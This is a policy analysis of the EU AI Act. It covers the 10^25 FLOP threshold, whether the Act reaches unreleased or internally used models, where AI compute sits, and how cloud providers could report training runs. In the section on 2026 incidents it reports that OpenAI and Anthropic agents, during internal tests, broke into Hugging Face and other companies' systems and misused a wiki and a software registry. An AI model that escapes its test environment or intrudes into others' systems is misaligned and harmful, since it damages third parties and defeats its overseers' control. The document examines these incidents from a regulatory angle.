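The Commission also has not said how many notifications it has received. There should be some, because developers that were training or planning a model with systemic risk on 2 August 2025, and meant to release it in the Union after that date, were to notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission also seems to have its own working list of developers of such models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the Union and who is therefore well placed to know, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the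 AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions in August 2026. To send those questions, the AI Office must have decided which companies belong in that group. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission has not published the recipients' names.

The Commission is reluctant to disclose even simpler facts. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), from the German technology site heise, reports that in September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the Union.

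Part of the delay may come from a transitional rule. Developers of models that were on the Union market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This covers GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and most of the other models in Epoch AI's estimates. The rule applies to a model's entire lifecycle, including later training, so an update in 2026 does not end the transitional period. A complete list could therefore be another ten months away, but that would not justify withholding an incomplete one.

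There is no official count of models above the threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, attributes the models with systemic risk to a handful of companies. Epoch AI counted 33 models in mid-2025. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because a company can have several models and Epoch AI's count includes some that are not on sale in the Union. The published list would settle whether they do.

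The threshold still appears to be 10^25, and no formal proposal for a new figure seems to be public. The Commission must adjust it by delegated act when technological developments make this necessary, and it can introduce other indicators, such as test scores. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an edition of its questions and answers from before the duties applied, already mentions changing the value or adding further thresholds.

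### Is training compute still the right measure?

The most serious objection to the threshold is that it does not count the computation a model uses after training. Models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before they answer, and they tend to do better when they have more computation for this. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning for one hard question, it performs about 8 × 10^16 operations. It would have to answer more than 700 million such questions to match the computation of the training run. One customer can therefore get a much more capable system than another from the same model by using an amount of extra computation that is negligible compared with the training run.

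Erben and colleagues accept this objection and add that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a new version of an old one. They say they would probably have made different recommendations if they had written a year earlier. They still consider training compute the best proxy available before deployment, because they judge the alternatives worse on the qualities that make it useful to a regulator.

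Run-time computation would be a poor replacement for the current measure, because the amount depends on the customer and the question, and nobody can state it for a model that is still in training. The current measure also captures some of the gain from reasoning, since developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning, which counts towards the total. The Commission has to address the rest through designation, where it can look at what a model does. This arrangement is reasonable in principle, but it depends on the Commission designating models in practice, and no designation is publicly known.

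The objection is stronger against a threshold meant to mark a certain level of danger. Because of better algorithms and longer reasoning, 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model every year. To keep covering models of the same capability, the Commission would have to lower the threshold repeatedly, and it would soon be supervising many companies. Erben and colleagues advise against this and would instead use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, whatever those models can do.

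That aim supports a higher figure instead. Epoch AI's count already exceeded the proposed range in mid-2025, and its projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP suggests that even a tenfold increase would not be enough. The Act's definition also favours raising the figure, since it ties high-impact capabilities to the most advanced models, and the European Commission confirms that it has no fixed level in mind.

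If the Commission raised the threshold, it would no longer be told in advance about training runs for the models it removed from the presumption. Notification itself is a small burden on a developer, but under the Act it comes with all the duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission therefore can't use the threshold to lighten those duties for older or weaker models without losing the notification as well. A separate, lower threshold for notification alone would avoid this, but it would probably take an amendment to the Act, because Article 52 ties the duty to notify to the same condition that triggers the classification.

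## Does the Act reach a run whose model is never released in Europe?

The AI Act probably does not reach a training run if the resulting model is neither released nor used in the Union. The Act applies to developers anywhere in the world once they place a model on the Union market, so the location of the run makes no difference. But a company that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP and then shelves it, or sells it only elsewhere, may have no duty to tell the Commission. If the company uses the model internally, the answer is less certain. Lawyers, members of the European Parliament and the Commission disagree about what brings a model within the Act's scope, and the Court of Justice has not settled the question.

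### The provisions

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the market in the Union, wherever they are established. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the Union as part of a commercial activity, and a free release can count. A Californian company that trains its model in Texas is therefore covered when it opens its service to businesses in Paris.

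Article 2(8) limits this by saying that the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market, as quoted by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) has a similar exception for models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Training a model is clearly development, so on these two provisions alone every training run would be outside the Act until the model is released.

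That is hard to reconcile with Article 52, which requires a developer to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the threshold. According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 112*, early notice helps the AI Office anticipate a model's arrival on the market and lets the developer start discussions with the Office. The recital calls early notice especially important for models that a developer plans to release as open source, because compliance measures are harder to apply after release.

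### Does a planned release count?

On one reading, the duty to notify binds a developer as soon as it plans to release the model in the Union. The European Commission comes closest to this view. Under its Guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and the developer of a model with systemic risk has to assess and reduce the risks from that point. The Commission repeated this position to Soares in September 2026 (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Its transitional rule of August 2025 also supports this reading, because it asked developers to give notice of models still in training that they meant to release in the Union.

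The Guidelines do not address a developer that has not decided whether to release its model in Europe. They call for it to estimate its training compute before the run, but they do not mention its sales plans. The Californian company could finish training, decide only then to sell in Paris, and notify the Commission months after the run had begun. The Commission would need internal business plans or correspondence with customers to show that the company had intended a European release all along.

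On a narrower reading, based on Article 2(8), nothing binds the developer until the model is on the Union market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* takes this view of the duties in Article 55, which include risk assessment and incident reporting. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, have also complained that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. They see this as a gap in the law and want it closed.

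Defenders of the narrower reading have to explain why Article 52 covers a threshold that a model has not yet met. They could answer that a model already on the market may be about to pass 10^25 FLOP through further training. Recital 112 is harder for them to explain, because the Office can only "anticipate" the release of a model that is not yet on the market. A recital cannot override an article, but it can help a court choose between two readings of one. The Commission's reading is more convincing for a model with a planned Union release, because an early warning has little value if it comes on the day of release.

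### Does internal use count?

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act generally exempts a developer from the Act's obligations for models if it uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". In a 2024 Q&A, the European Commission concluded that the exemption does not cover these models.

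The Act may not reach as far as the word "always" suggests. The recital's next sentence excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. By the Act's definition, such a model is not a general-purpose AI model, so it cannot be one with systemic risk either. Much therefore depends on whether a company is still developing a model or has put it to use.

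The European Commission's Guidelines give a more specific test, under which internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market when that use is essential to a product or service offered to others, or when it affects people's rights in the Union. This test may partly close the gap that distillation leaves in the compute count. If the Californian company sold only the smaller, distilled model in Paris, the large model behind it would arguably be essential to that product, and the company would have to notify the Commission of it as well. The company would reply that teaching the smaller model is development work and therefore exempt, and the Guidelines do not settle the question.

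*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for Apollo Research, sets out arguments on both sides and concludes that the Act can cover internal use. In Pistillo's reading, Article 2(8) exempts only work done before a company starts using a model internally. After that, the Act applies unless the company developed the model and uses it solely for scientific research, which Article 2(6) exempts separately.

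His argument is easier to make for AI systems than for the models inside them. Article 2(1)(a) also covers developers that put a system "into service", which the Act defines to include supplying one "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing them on the market. Apollo Research acknowledges that this leaves some uncertainty about whether the Act covers internal use of those models.

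The words "in the Union" narrow the argument further. Use by the Californian company's engineers in San Francisco is not use in the Union, though use by colleagues in a Dublin office could be. A company might therefore stay outside the Act just by keeping its European staff away from the model. Legislators can avoid this problem by naming internal use in the law. Pistillo cites California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models.

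The Commission has been less definite since the question became practical. In September 2026 it told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use of a model, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic had done, "might" count as placing the model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty.

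The New Indian Express quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, as saying that the Commission can enforce the law against any developer "starting from the testing phase" if the developer loses control of a model and this affects the Union's internal market. Article 2(1)(a) contains no such condition. This test would also be useless for notification, because nobody knows at the start of a run whether the developer will later lose control of the model.

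### Four cases

The table applies these readings to a run above 10^25 FLOP that takes place outside the Union.

| What happens to the model | If a planned Union release is enough | If only an actual release counts | If internal use can also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released in the Union | The developer must notify within two weeks of estimating that the run will pass the threshold | The duty begins at release | The duty begins at release, or earlier if internal use comes first |
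| Released only elsewhere | No duty, unless the developer had planned a Union release | No duty, unless the model reaches the Union inside another company's product | A duty if the developer also uses the model in a way that counts |
| Used only inside the company | No duty without a plan to release it in the Union | No duty | A duty if the use is essential to a product or service, or affects people's rights in the Union |
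| Trained and then shelved | A duty if the developer planned a Union release when it made its estimate | No duty | No duty unless the company used the model before shelving it |

A model sold only in the United States can reach Europe if an American customer builds it into an app and sells the app in Paris. The European Commission then treats the model as placed on the Union market and holds the original developer responsible. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use in the Union. In that case the company that sells the app becomes the model's provider, so a small software firm could have to notify the Commission of a training run it knows almost nothing about.

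A shelved model is hard to deal with even under the Commission's reading of the Act. The developer may already have notified the Commission of it, and the Commission considers that the duties last until the model is retired. But the Guidelines' section on notification has no procedure for a developer that cancels a model.

### Hugging Face and the other escapes of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and had been taking part in an internal evaluation. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI later attributed the breach mainly to an internal research model that it had never released, according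 to The Next Web.

If the Act applies only once a model is released, the unreleased model was outside it, and any duty to report the incident depended on Sol's role in it. The Guidelines suggest that the Act could still apply, because they treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. An unreleased version can therefore have the same legal status as one already on sale. To apply this, the AI Office would have to know which pre-training run OpenAI's research model came from.

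The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This exception is of limited help here because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not intended its agents to break into another company. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was more cautious and told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models in testing.

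Accounts also differ on how Brussels found out. "We learned of it from a corporate blog," Benifei complained in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, published on 28 July. Three days later, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had just disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during tests.

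Both accounts can be true if Benifei meant Parliament. Since Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, the officials presumably meant that OpenAI told them before its own announcement on 21 July. They gave no date, so the Commission may have had several days' notice or only a few hours'. OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

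The record for two other incidents is less complete. From 11 May to 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a noticeboard. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits. By 7 September the Commission had an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when it had arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). On 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident, but it linked to its own article from earlier that month, so its information may have been out of date.

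Euractiv's main story was about RubyGems, an online software registry that OpenAI's agents had targeted in May. A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report. The incident became known through independent researchers. OpenAI said its agents had carried out harmless tasks there, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Constantin writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that they cover whether models run in environments they cannot escape. She also cites a report in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which her own outlet had not verified, that OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests after the Office found their voluntary documents insufficient. According to Mondaq, such a request must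 concern a developer's compliance with Article 53 or 55. By asking about test environments, the Commission therefore implies that these duties extend to testing, at least for models it considers covered. If a company refused to answer on the basis of Article 2(8), the dispute could reach the Court of Justice.

### Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only a restricted release. The Act's definition of making a model available has no minimum number of customers, so supplying the model to a single business in the Union would meet it. If every recipient was outside the Union, the model was in the same position as one released only in the United States.

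The AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to get access to Mythos, according to The Next Web. The New Indian Express connects the delay to American export control orders and quotes an unnamed EU official who admits such a delay could happen again. The Union eventually tested the model, and the Commission has since promised a blueprint for "structured access". The case therefore concerns access more than the Act's scope, because the Office could not examine Mythos promptly even if the Act covered it from the start.

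OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra and then withheld it in September 2026. It is the clearest example of the fourth case in the table, and the one about which least is known. Neither the Commission nor OpenAI appears to have said whether the Office knew of the run. If OpenAI planned to release the model in the Union, then on the Commission's reading it had to submit a notification around the start of training, and withholding the model later did not remove that duty. Because it is numbered 6.1, the model may share a pre-training run with one OpenAI already sells. If it does, the Guidelines would treat the two as one model, and withholding the newer version would not take it outside the Act.

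### Should the Act cover such runs?

Research freedom is a reason to leave unreleased models out of the Act. Companies and universities train many models that never become products, and reporting each one would burden them and be of little use to the Office. This argument is much weaker at 10^25 FLOP, because few organisations can afford such a run and a notification can be short. It is stronger against the duties that come with notification, such as evaluations and risk assessments, which could slow down work on a model that its developer later abandons.

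The limits of jurisdiction are a better reason. If an American company trains a model in Texas for American customers, nobody in the Union has bought or used it. Gori describes the Act as "product legislation", and in product law a country normally has authority because the product is sold there. If the Union demanded reports on runs with no European connection, other governments could demand reports from Mistral on its runs in France.

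The case for including these runs is that a model can do damage before anyone sells it. Lagodinsky told MLex that the risk arises with "technological availability" rather than with release to the public. The Hugging Face break-in supports his view, since OpenAI had never released the model it considered chiefly responsible. Internal use can also last a long time. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. He is particularly concerned about companies that use their best models to develop the next ones. If they keep those models to themselves, regulators would not see the most capable ones under a law that applies only from release, and a developer could postpone supervision by not selling its model.

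The jurisdiction argument is much weaker for companies that sell other models in the Union, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which the Commission already supervises. Legislators could require these companies to report every training run above the threshold, whatever they plan to do with the model, and apply the heavier duties only to models they release or use. This would cover most of the developers in Epoch AI's estimates, but it would not cover developers with no business in the Union. It would probably require amending the Act.

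## Where are the large computers, and what does EU law ask of their operators?

About three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, and roughly 5 per cent in the European Union. The AI Act imposes no duties on a company merely because it owns or operates large computers. An operator comes under the Act's rules on general-purpose models only if it also develops such models. Other EU laws make data-centre operators report on electricity use and cyberattacks, but none makes them report training runs.

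This matters for enforcement because the Commission currently relies on the developer's own figure, and the operator is the only outside company that could confirm it.

### Shares by country

The best-documented estimate comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which identified individual machines from company announcements, news reports and official rankings. It measures each machine's capacity in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips. In March 2025 the American machines in its dataset were equivalent to 850,000 H100s, the Chinese ones to 110,000 and those in the Union to 50,000, which puts the Union's share at a little under 5 per cent.

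The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, so the researchers think each country's true total is probably five to ten times higher. For the Union, that would mean the equivalent of 250,000 to 500,000 H100s. They consider the national shares fairly reliable because they checked them against other data, but warn that adding a single system can noticeably change them. The dataset covers government machines better than company ones, and governments own many of Europe's large machines, so the Union's share may be somewhat overstated.

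Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a newer estimate, uses customs records and finds that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. This method can count chips whose destination nobody has announced, but smuggling makes it less reliable. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charts Epoch AI's data on computing capacity by region, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

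The two methods give similar results for the United States, although Epoch AI's researchers worked on both. *Compute Forecast*, from the scenario project Europe 2031, also estimates Europe's share at about 5 per cent. It seems safe to say that the Union's share is small, but not that it is exactly 5 per cent.

Some widely quoted figures do not measure AI computing power specifically. Euronews (2026) reports that the United States had 5,427 data centres in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country. That count gives a small company's server building the same weight as a site with a million AI chips. The market research firm Synergy puts the American share of capacity at 54 per cent, but its figures cover the big cloud companies' data centres in general, many of which contain few AI chips.

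### The largest sites

Epoch AI also estimates the capacity of individual sites from satellite images, building permits and company statements. The five with the most computing power are all in the United States.

| Site | Owner | Power for computing equipment (MW) | Capacity (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
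| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

If all of Colossus 2 were used for one training run at 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed, the run would pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than five hours.

The list has 99 sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites are American, although Epoch AI includes smaller ones abroad to improve geographical balance. It acknowledges that the list omits many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could have a lot of computing power.

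A missing site can still be big enough for a large training run. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s pass 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and draw only about 10 megawatts. The Union's small share of world capacity is therefore enough for many such runs, but not for the very largest unless a developer can obtain a substantial part of all the chips in Europe.

### Who owns and who uses the machines

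A data centre's location and its owner's nationality give different governments authority over it. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, examines how much computing power is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own it, and where the makers of its chips come from. The study covered nine public cloud providers that together have about 70 per cent of the market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, it found 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. Of these, 132 had AI chips. Those regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips for training. The count does not show how many chips each region contains, and it leaves out machines that companies such as Meta build for themselves.

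*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operate 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent of the total by investment value. For projects reported to involve AI, the American share by value is 56 per cent. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the total value. If those projects are excluded, American companies operate about three quarters of the remaining value. The data end in the third quarter of 2024 and measure investment, which the researchers describe as a rough proxy for computing power. They also cover the whole world outside the United States, so the American share within the Union could differ.

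The Union has a territorial claim over a US-owned data centre in Ireland or Spain, but not over one in Texas. National authorities can inspect the European site, and EU laws on data centres apply to it as they would to a European company's site. The US government can also give orders to the parent company. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China both have laws requiring their companies to hand over data wherever it is stored. When two governments claim authority over the same site, the outcome depends on their power to enforce their claims and on how far the company cooperates.

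Several companies also often share one site. In Europe, co-location firms build and run data centres and lease space in them to others. SOMO's *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* describes the large American technology companies as the biggest customers of these firms and as major owners of data centres. A cloud company may install its chips in a co-location firm's building and rent them to a developer. The landlord knows how much electricity the cloud company uses, but only the cloud company can see how many chips the developer used and for how long. A law that addressed "data-centre operators" without defining the term could easily put a reporting duty on the landlord, which has the less useful information.

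OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, normally rent their computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. These suppliers could confirm the amount of computation that either developer declares. Before SpaceX took it over, xAI was the only large company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of the machines it used.

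### What the gigafactories would change

In 2025 the Commission announced that it wanted to use public and private money to support up to five "AI gigafactories" in the Union, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. If the chips were Nvidia B200s, which are about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, five sites would have the equivalent of roughly 1.15 million H100s. That would be several times the Union's capacity in early 2025 but less than Colossus 2 has today, and other countries will have built more by the time the gigafactories open.

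Money is one obstacle to the Union's goal of tripling its data-centre capacity, but a study by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, finds that the main limits are land, water, power generation and the electricity grid. These constraints are pushing new sites towards the Nordic countries and the Iberian peninsula.

For oversight, the funding may matter more than the number of chips. A public body that helps pay for a data centre can set conditions in the contract, such as requiring the operator to identify its large customers and keep records of their chip use for the AI Office. The Union could do this without amending the AI Act, and could try out a reporting system at a few sites before deciding whether to require one by law. Developers that dislike the conditions could rent elsewhere, so the trial would test how well the records work but would not measure how much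 training takes place in the Union.

### Operators under the AI Act

Article 2 lists who the Act applies to, including providers and deployers of AI systems, importers, distributors and providers of general-purpose models. A compute provider can fall into one of these groups through its other activities, but not by renting out chips.

The Commission's investigative powers over general-purpose models also apply to developers. Article 91 lets it demand documents and further information from "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned", meaning the developer. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code, and the developer must supply what the Office needs. If a Californian developer rents 20,000 chips from a cloud firm in Texas, neither article lets the Commission send that firm a binding request.

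The Commission has wider powers under the Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online platforms. It can demand information from any business that may reasonably be aware of facts about a suspected infringement by a very large platform. A similar provision in the AI Act would let the Commission question a compute provider about a particular developer, without imposing a general duty to report.

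In the meantime, the Commission can use Article 91 to ask the developer for any additional information needed to assess whether it complies with the Act. This should include the developer's rental contract and invoices, which come from the cloud firm and would be harder to alter than an internal estimate. The Commission could also ask the cloud firm to confirm these documents voluntarily, but the firm could refuse, perhaps because its contract promises the customer confidentiality.

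Operators that train their own models have the full duties of a developer for those models. Google, for example, must notify the Commission of a Gemini model that meets the condition for systemic risk, and the Commission can ask how Google trained it. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, but its duties for Gemini do not require it to report what Anthropic does with them, and an Article 91 request about Gemini would not cover that use either. The same applies to any other cloud company with its own model.

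Article 55 covers data centres indirectly, by requiring the developer of a model with systemic risk to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure". Recital 115 mentions securing the model's parameters, algorithms, servers and datasets, and controlling both digital and physical access. Physical security is as relevant as network security because anyone who copies the parameters gets the result of the whole training run.

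When the developer rents its machines, the cloud firm controls the doors, the guards and much of the network. The developer remains responsible to the Commission and has to obtain suitable security from the firm by contract. To prove that it has, it would normally have to say who runs the site and how it is protected. The AI Office could therefore learn the location of a training run by asking about security, even though the notification form does not require it. The Commission's view that duties begin with the large pre-training run supports asking during training, when the partly trained parameters are already on the machines. A developer that reads Article 2(8) more narrowly would dispute this.

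### Other EU laws on data centres

The next table shows what an official looking for a training run in the Union would learn from four other laws, one of which is still a proposal.

| Law | Companies covered | Information | What it reveals about a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Efficiency Directive | Owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment | Yearly figures on location, size, energy, water and waste heat | The site exists and uses a certain amount of electricity |
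| NIS2 Directive | Cloud and data-centre service companies above a certain size | Registration details and reports of significant cyber incidents | Possibly a theft or break-in that affects the run |
| Data Act | Cloud companies with customers in the Union | The jurisdiction that applies to the infrastructure behind each service | The country whose law applies, but no customers |
| Cloud and AI Development Act (proposed) | Cloud companies that handle sensitive work | Ownership and location, graded in four tiers | Who controls the infrastructure, but no workloads |

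The Energy Efficiency Directive provides the most useful data. Its reporting threshold of 500 kilowatts is very low for AI, since five of the racks developers now use for training together exceed it. Any site in the Union that could carry out a run above 10^25 FLOP in a reasonable time should therefore be in the reporting system, unless it serves defence or civil protection, which the directive exempts. Operators report to a European database, but the public sees mostly aggregated figures.

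The reports are annual, and they cover the whole site rather than individual customers. Suppose the Californian company rented its 20,000 chips in Spain. At 1,000 watts each, they would use about 43 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. The site's annual report would include this in a total that could also cover chatbots, film rendering and a bank's records. The total would be useful mainly if the company were the site's only customer, because an AI Office engineer could then compare it with the energy figure in the model's technical documentation.

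NIS2, the Union's cybersecurity directive, aims to keep services running and secure. Cloud and data-centre companies must give national authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A developer reports a serious incident involving its model to the AI Office. If somebody stole a model from a Dublin data centre, a national authority and the AI Office might each receive only part of the information. NIS2's definition of a data-centre service excludes data centres that a company runs only for its own purposes, so a developer's private cluster may not be covered on that basis.

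The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, mainly governs who may obtain and use data, especially data generated by connected products. It also protects cloud customers by making it easier to change providers and by requiring providers to guard against foreign governments' access to data held in the Union where this would conflict with EU law. A duty to report customers to an authority would have a different aim, but nothing in the Data Act rules it out.

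The Cloud and AI Development Act deals with dependence on foreign companies. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes four "sovereignty tiers" that require more European ownership and more local infrastructure as the work becomes more sensitive. The aim is to keep non-EU companies from operating the cloud infrastructure for sensitive work. The act still appears to be a proposal that Parliament and the Council of the EU have to agree on. A duty to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power would fit naturally in the act, because it already covers the companies that rent it out. From what is publicly known, however, the tiers concern the supplier's nationality and not what the customer does with the chips.

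### Compute providers as record keepers

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues propose using compute providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. They compare this role to that of airlines, which check passengers' identities, and banks, which keep transaction records to prevent money laundering. A provider would secure its infrastructure, record how much computing power customers use, verify certain facts about that use, and cut off customers who break the rules.

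Record keeping is the easiest of these because providers already record each customer's chips and hours for billing. They also measure power draw and network traffic to keep the machines working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 technical methods of overseeing AI hardware and rates the use of such records as deployable now.

Chip-hours set an upper limit on training compute. An H100 at its full 16-bit speed performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations per hour, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes at least 2.8 million chip-hours. The Californian company rented 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours, and could have performed at most about 1.5 × 10^26 operations at that speed. Its declared total of 6.2 × 10^25 is 40 per cent of that maximum, which is plausible. If it had declared 9 × 10^24, just under the Act's threshold, the chips would have averaged 6 per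 cent of their rated speed, and the AI Office would have good reason to ask how the company had used the remaining capacity.

The company may have an innocent explanation, such as having trained several smaller models, run experiments, or used some of the chips to answer customers' questions. Heim and colleagues think providers could usually distinguish training from other work by patterns in chip use and network traffic, without looking at the customer's code. This might not work against a customer who tried to disguise a run, which is a separate technical problem. Heim and colleagues also say a provider cannot currently establish which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer carried out a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

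A record of chip use is of limited value if nobody knows who the customer is. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes customer identity checks borrowed from banking. The provider would check who is behind an account once the customer's use passed a threshold, defined as a total number of operations. It would keep records and report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Egan and Heim wrote for the United States and were worried about foreign militaries and dangerous models. For the AI Office's purposes, the provider would have to report every customer above the threshold, whatever its profile.

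A customer can try to stay below such a threshold by dividing its work among several providers. Egan and Heim suggest that providers cooperate with one another and with the government to detect this. Ansari considers identification straightforward for a single provider but coordination between providers difficult. A central authority could add up the providers' reports, but it would mistake one customer using three shell companies for three small customers unless each provider had established the real owner behind the account.

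Customer identification does little when a company trains on its own machines. Heim and colleagues say that a developer should not be able to avoid the rules by calling its use internal, and Egan and Heim allow for including such companies. But applying the duty to Google DeepMind would only produce a second report from the same corporate group.

### The American attempt

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closer to this model than any EU law. It told the Commerce Department to require developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and power. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s depending on numerical precision.

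The order also told the department to propose a rule for cloud companies. The proposal, published in January 2024, would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one of those customers trained a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The identification requirement carried out an earlier order, which President Trump signed in January 2021 to combat cyberattacks launched from rented American servers.

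None of this would have applied to the example run in Texas. The customer was American, the run used 6.2 × 10^25 operations, and 20,000 H100s are well below the capacity threshold for clusters. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the scheme to domestic customers for similar reasons. A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required cluster operators to identify any customer, foreign or domestic, who rented enough computing power to train a very large model, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

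The Commerce Department collected some information from developers through surveys in early 2024. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports on large models and clusters, but it finalised neither this rule nor the one for cloud companies. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order.

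The rule for cloud companies never took effect, so Ansari goes too far in arguing that the order demonstrated that reporting by cloud providers is operationally feasible. The order did show that a government could write workable definitions and thresholds, but it gives no evidence of how many reports cloud companies would have filed or how accurate those reports would have been.

American interest in cloud customers then came mainly from export policy. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies can rent the same chips in other countries. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned such rentals of export-controlled chips. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because a cloud company can limit or stop a customer's access at any time, whereas a government cannot take back an exported chip. In 2024 and January 2026, the House of Representatives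 passed versions of a Remote Access Security Act, which would bring rented chips under export-control law. A broader export rule from the last days of the Biden administration included security and reporting conditions for data centres abroad, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

A narrower federal rule arrived on 16 November 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A data centre that does not answer questions about its customers is treated as potentially in violation. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain licences. The rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies can still rent computing power there.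 ChinaTalk also doubts that the administration will enforce the rule consistently.

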